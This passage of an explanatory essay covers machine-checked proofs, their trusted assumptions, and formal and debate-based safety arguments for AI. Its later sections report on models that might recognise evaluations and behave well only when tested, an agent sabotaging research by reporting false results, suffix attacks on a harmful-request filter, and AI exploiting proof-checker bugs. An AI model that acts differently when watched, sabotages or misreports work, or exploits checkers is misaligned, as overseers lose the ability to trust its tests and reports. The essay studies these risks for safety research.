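In one of their simulations, a rule that adopted any change that looked better on eight tasks made at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 per cent of runs. Stricter tests need far more data. Under a general formula from Wu and colleagues, about 2,400 tasks are enough for a 90 per cent chance of accepting a first proposal that raises the score by ten percentage points. For a gain of one percentage point, the formula gives about 240,000 tasks. Other tests may need fewer, but the Darwin Gödel Machine never used more than 200 tasks to judge a version.

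The guarantee covers only the score on the chosen kind of task. It assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample, that the objective stays the same, and that the software that runs the tests works correctly and cannot be altered by the system. A Gödel machine may rewrite its own proof searcher if it can prove that this is useful, but a statistical Gödel machine must not change its tests, because results from the old tests do not justify replacing them.

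## What a verified program or neural network still takes for granted

A proof about a program can cover every input, so it avoids the sampling error that a statistical guarantee has to allow for. It still assumes that the software that checked it works, and that the formal claim matches what people wanted to know. The trusted base of a checked proof is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what people take it to mean. For a theorem in Lean, it consists of:

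- the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks every step
- the logic and the axioms that the kernel accepts
- the formal statement of the theorem, with all its definitions
- the compiler and runtime that turn the kernel into a working program
- the hardware

A proof about a program in use needs more, because it also has to describe the disk, the network and the operating system.

Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, lists four questions to ask about a Lean proof, particularly one that an AI wrote: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* applies these questions to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

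### Getting the statement right

Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's last theorem in which a, b and c can be any natural numbers. The statement is false, though it looks correct, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but nobody can prove it. Mistakes of this kind tend to come to light. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone writes a condition that nothing can satisfy, Lean will accept a trivial proof of whatever is supposed to follow from it.

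Some statements are also very long. Stating the Hodge conjecture formally currently takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thinks the proof itself is the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would usually make the theorem false.

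Of the 290 theorems with Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the formalizations were finished.

Even when the main statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that this happened with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. An AI asked to prove a theorem in Lean can change the argument until the code compiles, so code that compiles does not show that the original text was correct. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the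 halting problem. That is a worst-case result, and it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different proofs. But no machine has checked the written proof from which readers of the paper learn the argument.

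The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check because it takes one line and uses a definition that was already in Mathlib. Mathematicians could see what the 17 million lines were supposed to prove without reading them.

Compiling the code can be a practical obstacle. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalization of the proof of Fermat's last theorem. His computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

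### Bugs in the kernel

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. The conjecture is that if we start with any positive integer and keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number x with 3x + 1, we always reach 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. When the kernel processed one unusual kind of definition, it dropped some of the definition's parameters before checking them. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, and therefore any statement. The developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug.

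Users can guard against such bugs by running a second, independently written checker, though in this case that failed too. The checker nanoda did examine the missing parameters, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug, and the false proof was built to get past both checkers. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it.

Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found a few days earlier with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) announced fixes for three more that AI testing had exposed. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people found very few such bugs in earlier years, and attributes the sudden increase to AI models that are good at finding them. Some users worried that an AI would exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner has not seen a model do this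 unless someone explicitly asked it to.

A Lean user can also enlarge the trusted base without noticing. Lean can evaluate an expression by its logical definition or, to save time, by running compiled code and trusting the answer. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a function that extracts part of a text. If the requested part began at an extremely large position, the logical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole original. The two answers implied that an empty text equals a non-empty one, which gave a very short proof of Fermat's last theorem. The kernel was not at fault here. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and for this one it listed the three standard axioms and a fourth for the compiled code. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses only the three standard axioms.

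### Checkers with proofs of their own

In October 2026 Lean began shipping with con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof interprets everything that con-leche accepts in terms of sets. Con-leche therefore never accepts a contradiction, as long as the set theory is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent Lean could not have proved this without a premise of this kind.

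Trusting con-leche also means trusting Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof about it. A bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. The compiler and runtime may have bugs too. To guard against compiler and runtime bugs, Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and used another tool to prove that the translation follows the same checking method. A compiler bug could make both versions accept a faulty proof only if it affected two unrelated compilers in the same way.

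Proofs about Lean programs assume that Lean's runtime works correctly. In April 2026, a specially made 156-byte ZIP file caused one of the runtime's file-reading functions to write past the end of its memory, and no theorem about a program written in Lean would have ruled that out.

Every checker that people ran on the Riemann proof accepted it, including nanoda, which took 28 minutes. Andrew Sutherland, who ran the tests at MIT, put the chance of a problem at approximately zero. This seems reasonable, because to be wrong and still pass, the proof would have to exploit different bugs in several programs at once, including one that comes with a consistency proof.

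### Verified compilers and distributed systems

Before 2026, most of the evidence about what machine-checked proofs are worth came from software. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, are natural to verify because a mistake in one can make a correct program run incorrectly. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing C compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code.

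Xavier Leroy and others proved that programs compiled by CompCert behave like their source code. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes a team that tested CompCert alongside other compilers. After about six CPU-years of testing, the team had found none of the errors in CompCert's middle stages that it had found in all the other compilers. It did find errors in CompCert's first stage, which had no proof at the time. Other errors came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the fact that certain instructions have only 16 bits for a memory offset. CompCert could therefore generate instructions that the real processor doesn't have, even though the proof was correct for the processor as described.

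*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that keep copies of data on several servers. Each had a machine-checked proof that its servers stay consistent in a defined sense. The team found 16 bugs over more than eight months of reading code and testing. The shim layer in the table is the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.

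| System | Statement of the requirements | Verification tools | Shim layer | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs could make servers crash or hang. Verdi's shim layer, for example, assumed that a client's request always arrives in one piece and that a server never crashes while writing to disk. A client could also hide a second command inside an ordinary request. Another crash occurred in code that Verdi had generated from a verified function. The function was logically correct, but its proof treated memory as unlimited, and the code ran out of memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

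The bugs in the requirements did not affect the running systems, but they weakened what the proofs established. IronFleet's servers recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once, as most applications expect. The requirements did not include this behaviour, so when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch it off, the system still passed verification. In Chapar, a test program checked a condition immediately after making sure it was true, so the check could never fail. Two of the bugs in IronFleet's tools could make the tools approve incorrect programs.

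None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. Protocols are hard to get right, and mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that the fair comparison is with systems that developers had checked by other means at the same cost. The study does not resolve this objection, and three research prototypes would be too few to do so.

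### The assumptions behind seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with one another. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that its 8,700 lines of C do what a formal description requires. The work exposed 144 bugs in the C code that testing had missed. Its developers state what they assume:

- The hardware behaves as its manual describes.
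- About 600 lines of assembly code are correct, as is the code that starts the system.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly.
- Devices that can write to memory directly are either switched off or trustworthy.

The original proof also assumed a correct C compiler. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein removed that assumption for one type of processor by proving that the compiled instructions match the C code.

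The assumption about hardware is the hardest to remove. In 2018 researchers published Meltdown, an attack that lets an ordinary program on many Intel processors read memory the processor is supposed to reserve for the kernel. A proof that relies on the processor to protect that memory is still valid, but its premise is false on those processors.

### How much work the proofs took

De Moura said in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that proving software free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so it was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography. The table gives some examples. The line counts for CompCert and IronFleet include the programs themselves.

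| Project | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert, as of 2009 | 42,000 lines | 3 person-years |
| seL4 | 200,000 lines of proof | about 20 person-years, including new tools |
| IronFleet | 34,000 lines | 3.7 person-years |
| Kepler conjecture (how densely spheres can be packed) | a large collaboration | 2003 to 2014 |
| Fermat's last theorem, by AI | 13 million lines | 11 days |

At seL4's rate of about 10,000 lines per person-year, 13 million lines would have taken 1,300 person-years. This comparison overstates the difference, because AI-written proofs are often wordy and Buzzard's own project to formalize the same theorem had a five-year plan, but the difference is still very large. De Moura (2026) reported in *Lean* that in early 2026 a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and then proved the new code correct. He noted that people had not expected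 this to be possible yet.

As proofs become easier to produce, the trusted base takes up a larger share of the remaining work. A person still has to decide whether 5,600 lines of definitions are right, or whether the requirements for a server should mention repeated requests. An AI can help by trying to prove statements that should follow from a definition. Fonseca and colleagues recommended a similar test, deliberately breaking a program to see whether it still passes verification. Checking proofs is also becoming a burden. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura writes that the present way of running independent checkers does not scale to that size.

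### Robustness of neural networks

Requirements are even harder to write down for a neural network, because people use one when they cannot say exactly what separates, for example, pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Researchers have therefore concentrated on robustness, a property they can define. A network is robust at an image x, within a distance ε, if it gives the same answer for every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most ε.

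In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that exact checks of this kind are NP-complete for networks made of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A small network shows why. Take a 3-SAT problem with m conditions on the variables p1 to pn, and let each variable be an input between 0 and 1. An alternative "p is true" counts as p, and "p is false" counts as 1 − p. The network computes a score in two parts:

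- For each condition, it adds the sum of the alternatives, or 1 if the sum is larger than 1.
- For each variable, it subtracts p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller.

Both parts need only one layer of ReLU units. For instance, the smaller of p and 1 − p equals p − ReLU(2p − 1). The score never exceeds m, and it reaches m only if every input is 0 or 1 and every condition holds. The network outputs "yes" if the score reaches m and "no" otherwise, so it outputs "no" when all inputs are 1/2. With ε = 1/2, the network is robust at this point exactly when the 3-SAT problem has no solution. In the earlier example with three variables and three conditions, the score is 1.5 at this point and 3 when all three inputs are 1, so the network is not robust there.

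(Strictly, it is the search for a counterexample that is NP-complete. A list of which units are positive serves as a certificate, because everything else is then a set of linear equations and inequalities that a computer can solve quickly.)

Practical verifiers begin with crude bounds and refine them. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) stays below 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the crude bound on the sum is 2, which is too high to prove the claim. If we treat positive and negative x separately, one of the terms is 0 in each case, and the bound falls to 1. The crude bound was too high because it allowed both terms to be 1 at once, which can't happen for any single x. Splitting into cases rules this out, but a network with 300 ReLU units whose inputs could be positive or negative could need 2^300 cases.

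Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLU units, and some of the checks took many hours. These networks are now a standard test in the annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition, where the best tools in recent rounds settle all 186 questions about them, with about two minutes allowed for each. In 2025 the competition had eight teams, with 16 regular and 9 additional groups of problems. The largest network in its collection, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million weights, but the questions about it allow only very small changes to an image. Success rates in the competition are weak evidence about networks in general, because the organisers and teams choose problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless.

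Proofs about neural networks also have a trusted base. Most verifiers treat a network's weights and sums as exact real numbers, but computers round them. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used these rounding errors to find images that changed a network's answer, even though a verifier had certified that no such images existed.

### Guarantees for larger networks

Another approach is to prove something about a simple procedure that uses the network. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved how far an image can be altered before that answer can change, measuring distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values. If the noise on each value has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the network gives the most common answer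 at least 84 per cent of the time, the distance is about 0.5. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in a typical test image, this changes each value by about a third of one brightness level out of 256.

The theorem holds for any network, however large. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues combined two networks with more than 800 million weights between them, and certified correct answers at this distance for 71 per cent of images in a standard test. Each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, because the procedure estimates a percentage, such as the 84 per cent, from a sample.

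Aounon Kumar and colleagues did something similar for language models in 2023, using a version of Llama 2 to filter out harmful requests. Attackers can sometimes get past such a filter by adding nonsense to the end of a request. The procedure therefore also runs the filter on copies of the request with the last one, two, and so on up to 20 word fragments removed, and rejects the request if the filter flags any version. If an attacker has added at most 20 fragments, one of the copies is the original request, so the procedure will reject the altered request whenever the filter flags the original. The filter flagged 92 per cent of the harmful requests in the test set.

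That proof is a few lines long and would be just as valid for a model a thousand times larger, but it establishes nothing about the model itself. The 92 per cent is a measurement, and how well it holds for other requests is a statistical question.

### Compact proofs

In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues tried to prove something about a network's overall accuracy from an understanding of how it works. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of several numbers. The main experiments used four numbers, each with 64 possible values, which makes about 16.8 million inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with the length of the list, reaching about 10^18 for ten numbers.

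The researchers had found that these networks pay most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. One of their proofs uses this to consider only the largest number, the next largest and the last one in the list, assuming worst-case values for the others. That leaves 64^3, or about 262,000, combinations, and the proof still guarantees an accuracy above 90 per cent. Shorter proofs guaranteed less. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and that for a given length, a more accurate understanding gave a better bound.

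Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues later extended this to networks that had learned another small mathematical task, combining elements of a group, such as rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs took 30 per cent of the time needed to try every input, and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. For the rest, the explanation behind the proof was incomplete or the guaranteed accuracy was lower.

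Gross and colleagues identified an obstacle that is likely to get worse in larger networks. An explanation of the weights is only approximate, and it leaves many small errors with no apparent pattern. A proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign. For 100 errors of size 0.01, the worst-case total is 1, whereas errors with random signs would typically add up to about 0.1. For a million errors of that size, the totals are 10,000 and about 10. A heuristic estimate would use the smaller total by assuming that the errors are unrelated, but a proof can use it only if someone can show that they are unrelated.

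## Proofs and assumptions in safety arguments for AI

A proof that a network gives the same answer for two similar images is only about the network's output. Whether an AI system harms anyone also depends on what its output leads to. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want proofs to cover those effects too. Their approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

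- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a proven limit on the probability that it fails to.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a water tank, and the specification requires the level never to exceed 200 centimetres. In the world model, the level rises by at most 1 centimetre a minute while the pump runs, and never rises while it is off. The controller reads the level every five minutes and runs the pump only if the reading is below 190. A tank that starts below 190 can therefore never get above 195. But if heavy rain, which the model leaves out, adds 2 centimetres a minute, the level can reach 205 between two readings.

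| Part | What deduction can establish | What needs other support |
|---|---|---|
| World model | what follows from the model, or that a simple model allows for everything a more detailed one does | that the world behaves as the model predicts |
| Specification | whether it contradicts itself, and what it implies | that it excludes what people want to avoid |
| Verifier | that the system meets the specification in the model | that the checker and its hardware work |
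| Deployment | nothing on its own | that the running system is the one in the proof |

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for errors in the model. Suppose that at each step, if the model has been right so far, it has at most a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong. A system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − 10^-6)^n. With one step a minute, this lower bound falls to 59 per cent after a year. If the risk per step is one in a billion, the bound after a year is 99.95 per cent. Only observation can show which of these risks is realistic.

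*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed that powerful hardware should run only programs that come with a proof that they meet a specification. An AI could write the program and find the proof. People would have to understand only the specification and the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines long. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which a neural network learned to add. An automated method turned what the network had learned into Python code, and a formal proof then showed that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

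Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing less than proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem (distinct from his incompleteness theorems), any statement that is true in every case allowed by a set of first-order axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable AI may well find.

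This inference is correct for a complete description of the computer, but it does not account for the length of proofs. A proof may have 2^300 cases, so failing to find a proof does not show that the system is vulnerable. An attacker is limited too, since a single harmful input among 2^300 may be just as hard to find. Most computer security depends on such limits. We can prove that a machine admits only users with the right key, but its security depends on the unproved premise that nobody can feasibly work out the key.

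### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) accepts that AI will probably get better at proving theorems, but he objects mainly that proofs are about systems of symbols, not about the world. Engineers formally verified the onboard software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of that risk. Eliminating every software fault would therefore cut the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

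Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. He argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating it in a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. We also lack the data to start such a simulation. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly estimates that such proofs would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

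A commenter on Dickson's post replied that many of the proposals are much narrower. A DNA synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens needs no model of the human body, because its specification is about strings of letters. This reply works for the list, but the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from it. Dickson's objection does apply to a more ambitious example from Dalrymple and colleagues, in which an AI verifies that any given sequence has a low risk of harmful uses.

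Omohundro replied with the example of bridges. Engineers have precise rules for building them and know when the rules apply, so an AI that designs a bridge could attach a proof that the design follows the rules. People who trust the rules could then trust the design, but their trust in the rules comes from long experience. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate later fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems more capable than people.

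Omohundro also pointed out that a proof about the future need not simulate it. A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring keeps the same total energy, which limits how far it can move. A short argument therefore covers all future times, just as the two-line proof about x(x + 1) covers every input. It is much less clear whether a human body or a large neural network has any equally simple and useful regularity.

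Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write a world model, though it doesn't make the assumptions true. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a safety proof has to account for every relevant effect of the system, which is more than an attacker needs to make a plan work in one situation.

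### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024, at first under Dalrymple. In November 2025 it cancelled a plan to pay a team to develop specialised AI for it. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general-purpose models had improved so quickly that Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no team would qualify. ARIA moved the plan's £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof.

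In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, who now directs the programme, sets out its plans as of May 2026. The programme originally aimed to build international agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. Ammann considers timely agreement less likely and focuses instead on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA gives the example of a verified firewall for internet connections between parts of power grids or water systems. A firewall handles only data, so it needs a much smaller world model than a virus does.

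For physical systems, Ammann hopes to use certificates such as Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state of a system so that the number never rises as the system moves from one state to the next. If every dangerous state has a higher number than the starting state, the system can never reach a dangerous state. Finding such a function for a power grid run by a neural network may be very hard, but an AI could search for one, and checking the result is much easier.

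Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and surrounding assumptions. She also asks how an outsider could know that a proof is about the system in use. Dickson had raised the same problem, noting that someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot see what is running at the other end.

### Rice's theorem

Some critics argue that nobody could certify an advanced AI even with a perfect world model. They often rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 about properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

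No program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever send a certain dangerous command. Suppose a program T could. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its outputs blocked and then sends the command. The new program would send the command if and only if P stops, so we could use T to determine whether P stops. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

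We can still certify particular programs as safe despite the theorem. For example, a program that only prints "hello" never sends the command, and the proof is trivial. We could run only programs that come with a proof of safety. By Rice's theorem, we would then reject some safe programs too, but we would not have to run an unsafe one.

### Claims that certification is impossible

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that even if someone built a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspected that any provably safe system would need an infeasible amount of computation, though neither his suspicion nor the paper's claim has been proved as a theorem.

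In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses proofs to argue that no method for certifying general AI can at once be sound (it never approves an unsafe system), complete (it recognises every safe one) and tractable (it runs in polynomial time). This is true of a method that has to handle every program. He grants that exhaustive search could in principle certify any one finite system, though it may take far too long.

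Hardware that requires proofs of safety is incomplete, because it may prevent an AI from taking safe actions whose proofs are too long. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this solution but considers the incompleteness a sacrifice, and his theorems do not determine how large a sacrifice it is. Omohundro replies that people need to verify only software designed for verification. Today's large neural networks were not designed this way. Tegmark and Omohundro expect ordinary code to replace them without a loss of performance, but extracting such code from a language model would be vastly harder than extracting it from a network that adds numbers.

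Gumbau Mezquita also claims that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether certain kinds of update preserve safety. But this does not rule out a guarantee for a particular changing system. Suppose a program outputs 2, and each update adds 2 to the output. The program never stops changing, but a short induction proves that its output is always even. Similarly, a fixed checker could allow updates that are more useful than this one, as long as each comes with a proof that it preserves safety.

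Another of his theorems is that an evolving system can fool any practical check that never rejects correct behaviour. The theorem assumes that the check looks only at what the system does on a finite list of inputs chosen in advance, so a system can behave well on those inputs and badly on all others. Many tests roughly fit this assumption, but a proof can cover infinitely many inputs without trying any of them.

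Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, considers how an AI could verify that it has understood its instructions. Even a simplified version of this problem is NP-complete, because an ambiguous term with two meanings can act as a true/false variable in 3-SAT. But 20 such terms have only about a million combined readings, which a computer can check quickly. Young also argues that no specification fully captures a concept like harm. This matters less if the specification is allowed to forbid some harmless actions too. The physical limits that Young recommends on a robot's speed and force do this.

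### Debate between AI systems

Many arguments about an AI's work, such as a case for a research plan, are not formal proofs and may be too long for a person to check. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having a second AI look for flaws in the first AI's argument while a person judges the debate between them.

Suppose an AI states the sum of 2^20 numbers, about a million, and the judge has time to look up only one of them. If the opponent disputes the total, the first AI has to state the sum of each half. The two sums must add up to the disputed total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong. The opponent picks a half whose sum is wrong, and they repeat the process. After 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge looks it up.

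If both sides of a debate play perfectly, a judge with polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If the same judge instead read a single written proof, it could settle only problems in NP, which most theorists believe is a much smaller class. Gumbau Mezquita objects that an overseer weaker than the AI has blind spots, but he assumes that the overseer's observations are fixed in advance. In a debate, the opponent chooses where the judge should look.

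This works only if the opponent can tell which half is wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described arguments whose flaw neither side can locate, which they had encountered in experiments with human debaters. For example, a fast test can show that a large number N is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose the first AI claims that N is prime because no number in the lower half of the possible divisors divides it, and none in the upper half does either. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but finding out which may be as hard as factoring N. If it has to guess at every split, it will probably dispute a true claim.

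Here the opponent could instead run the fast test for the judge. Other questions may have no such shortcut, and then the judge cannot tell a sound argument from one with a hidden flaw.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed different rules:

1. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability.
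3. The prover picks one of them and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until the judge can check what remains.

The estimator does not have to find the flaw. If one of 1,000 claims is false and nobody can tell which, it can give each a probability of 99.9 per cent. The prover then has no reliable way to pick a claim whose probability is off by more than 0.1 percentage points.

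Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, but they had to assume that the prover's argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its individual claims do not change the conclusion much. An argument with 1,000 independent steps, all of them necessary, is not stable. If each step has a probability of 99.99 per cent, the conclusion has a probability of about 90 per cent. If each step has a probability of 99.9 per cent, the conclusion's probability falls to about 37 per cent.

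By contrast, an argument from 1,000 measurements is stable if it only needs most of them to be right. The new rules therefore avoid hidden flaws partly by excluding long informal arguments in which every step matters. Formal proofs can also have many necessary steps, but a machine can check them without a debate. Nobody knows how many important questions about AI have stable arguments.

### Safety cases

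A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It can combine theorems, test results and expert judgement. British law has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, following the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people in 1988.

In 2025 Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer uses debate to train the agent to be honest. The argument has four main premises:

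- The agent has become good at the debate game.
- An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- The agent does not become much less honest in use.
- The setting tolerates some errors.

The first premise would fail if the agent held back during training, so the sketch requires guarantees that training explores enough possible behaviours. The second needs a debate protocol whose own assumptions hold. The developer supports the third by continuing to train the agent while it is in use. The fourth depends on how much harm a single action can do. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day and is honest in 99.9 per cent of them is dishonest ten times a day. That may be acceptable if each lapse spoils one experiment, but not if one lapse could cause a catastrophe.

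Suppose four premises together imply that the agent is safe, and each has a 90 per cent probability of being true. The probability that the agent is safe is then at least 60 per cent, however the premises are related, and at least about 66 per cent if they are independent. Buhl and colleagues list the open problems that researchers would have to solve to make the safety case convincing.

A premise can also be a mathematical conjecture. If someone proved that a system is safe provided that Goldbach's conjecture is true, the conjecture would probably be less of a concern than any other part of the safety argument.

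OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

### When a model suspects a test

Safety cases for AI usually rely on tests, and therefore on the premise that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use. This premise can be false even when nothing is trying to deceive the testers. A driverless car may complete a million miles without an accident, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars after getting used to them. They add that tests can hardly rule out the possibility that a system recognises when it is being tested and behaves well only then.

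The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model might misbehave in 1 per cent of the cases in which it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it never suspected a test, the chance that 1,000 tests would reveal no misbehaviour would be about 1 in 23,000. If it suspected a test in 96 per cent of cases, it could misbehave in only 40 of the 1,000 tests, and the chance of seeing no misbehaviour would rise to 67 per cent.

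The Institute's figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves differently when it suspects a test. If it also suspects tests in ordinary use, it might behave the same way in both settings. But anyone who relies on the test results now also needs evidence that it does.

### Recording, testing and dropping assumptions

The proposals differ in what they do with the assumptions they cannot prove.

| Approach | Where it records assumptions | How people can test them | What happens if one fails |
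|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | world model and specification | monitors compare observations with the model | a backup system takes over |
| Hardware that requires proofs | specification, checker and hardware design | audits and tamper sensors | the hardware can erase its cryptographic keys |
| Prover-estimator debate | conditions of the theorem | no general test for stability | the theorem no longer guarantees that honesty wins |
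| Safety case | list of claims with their evidence | experiments and reviews | the developer has to revise the case or stop using the system |

A monitor on the water tank would soon detect that the level was rising faster than the model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching a system off is not always safe, for example when it is controlling a moving car. The backup therefore needs its own safety argument, based on weaker assumptions. They also suggest approving a system only for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again. Neither measure helps much with the premise that a model's behavior in tests predicts its behavior in use, because no sensor directly shows why a model is behaving well.

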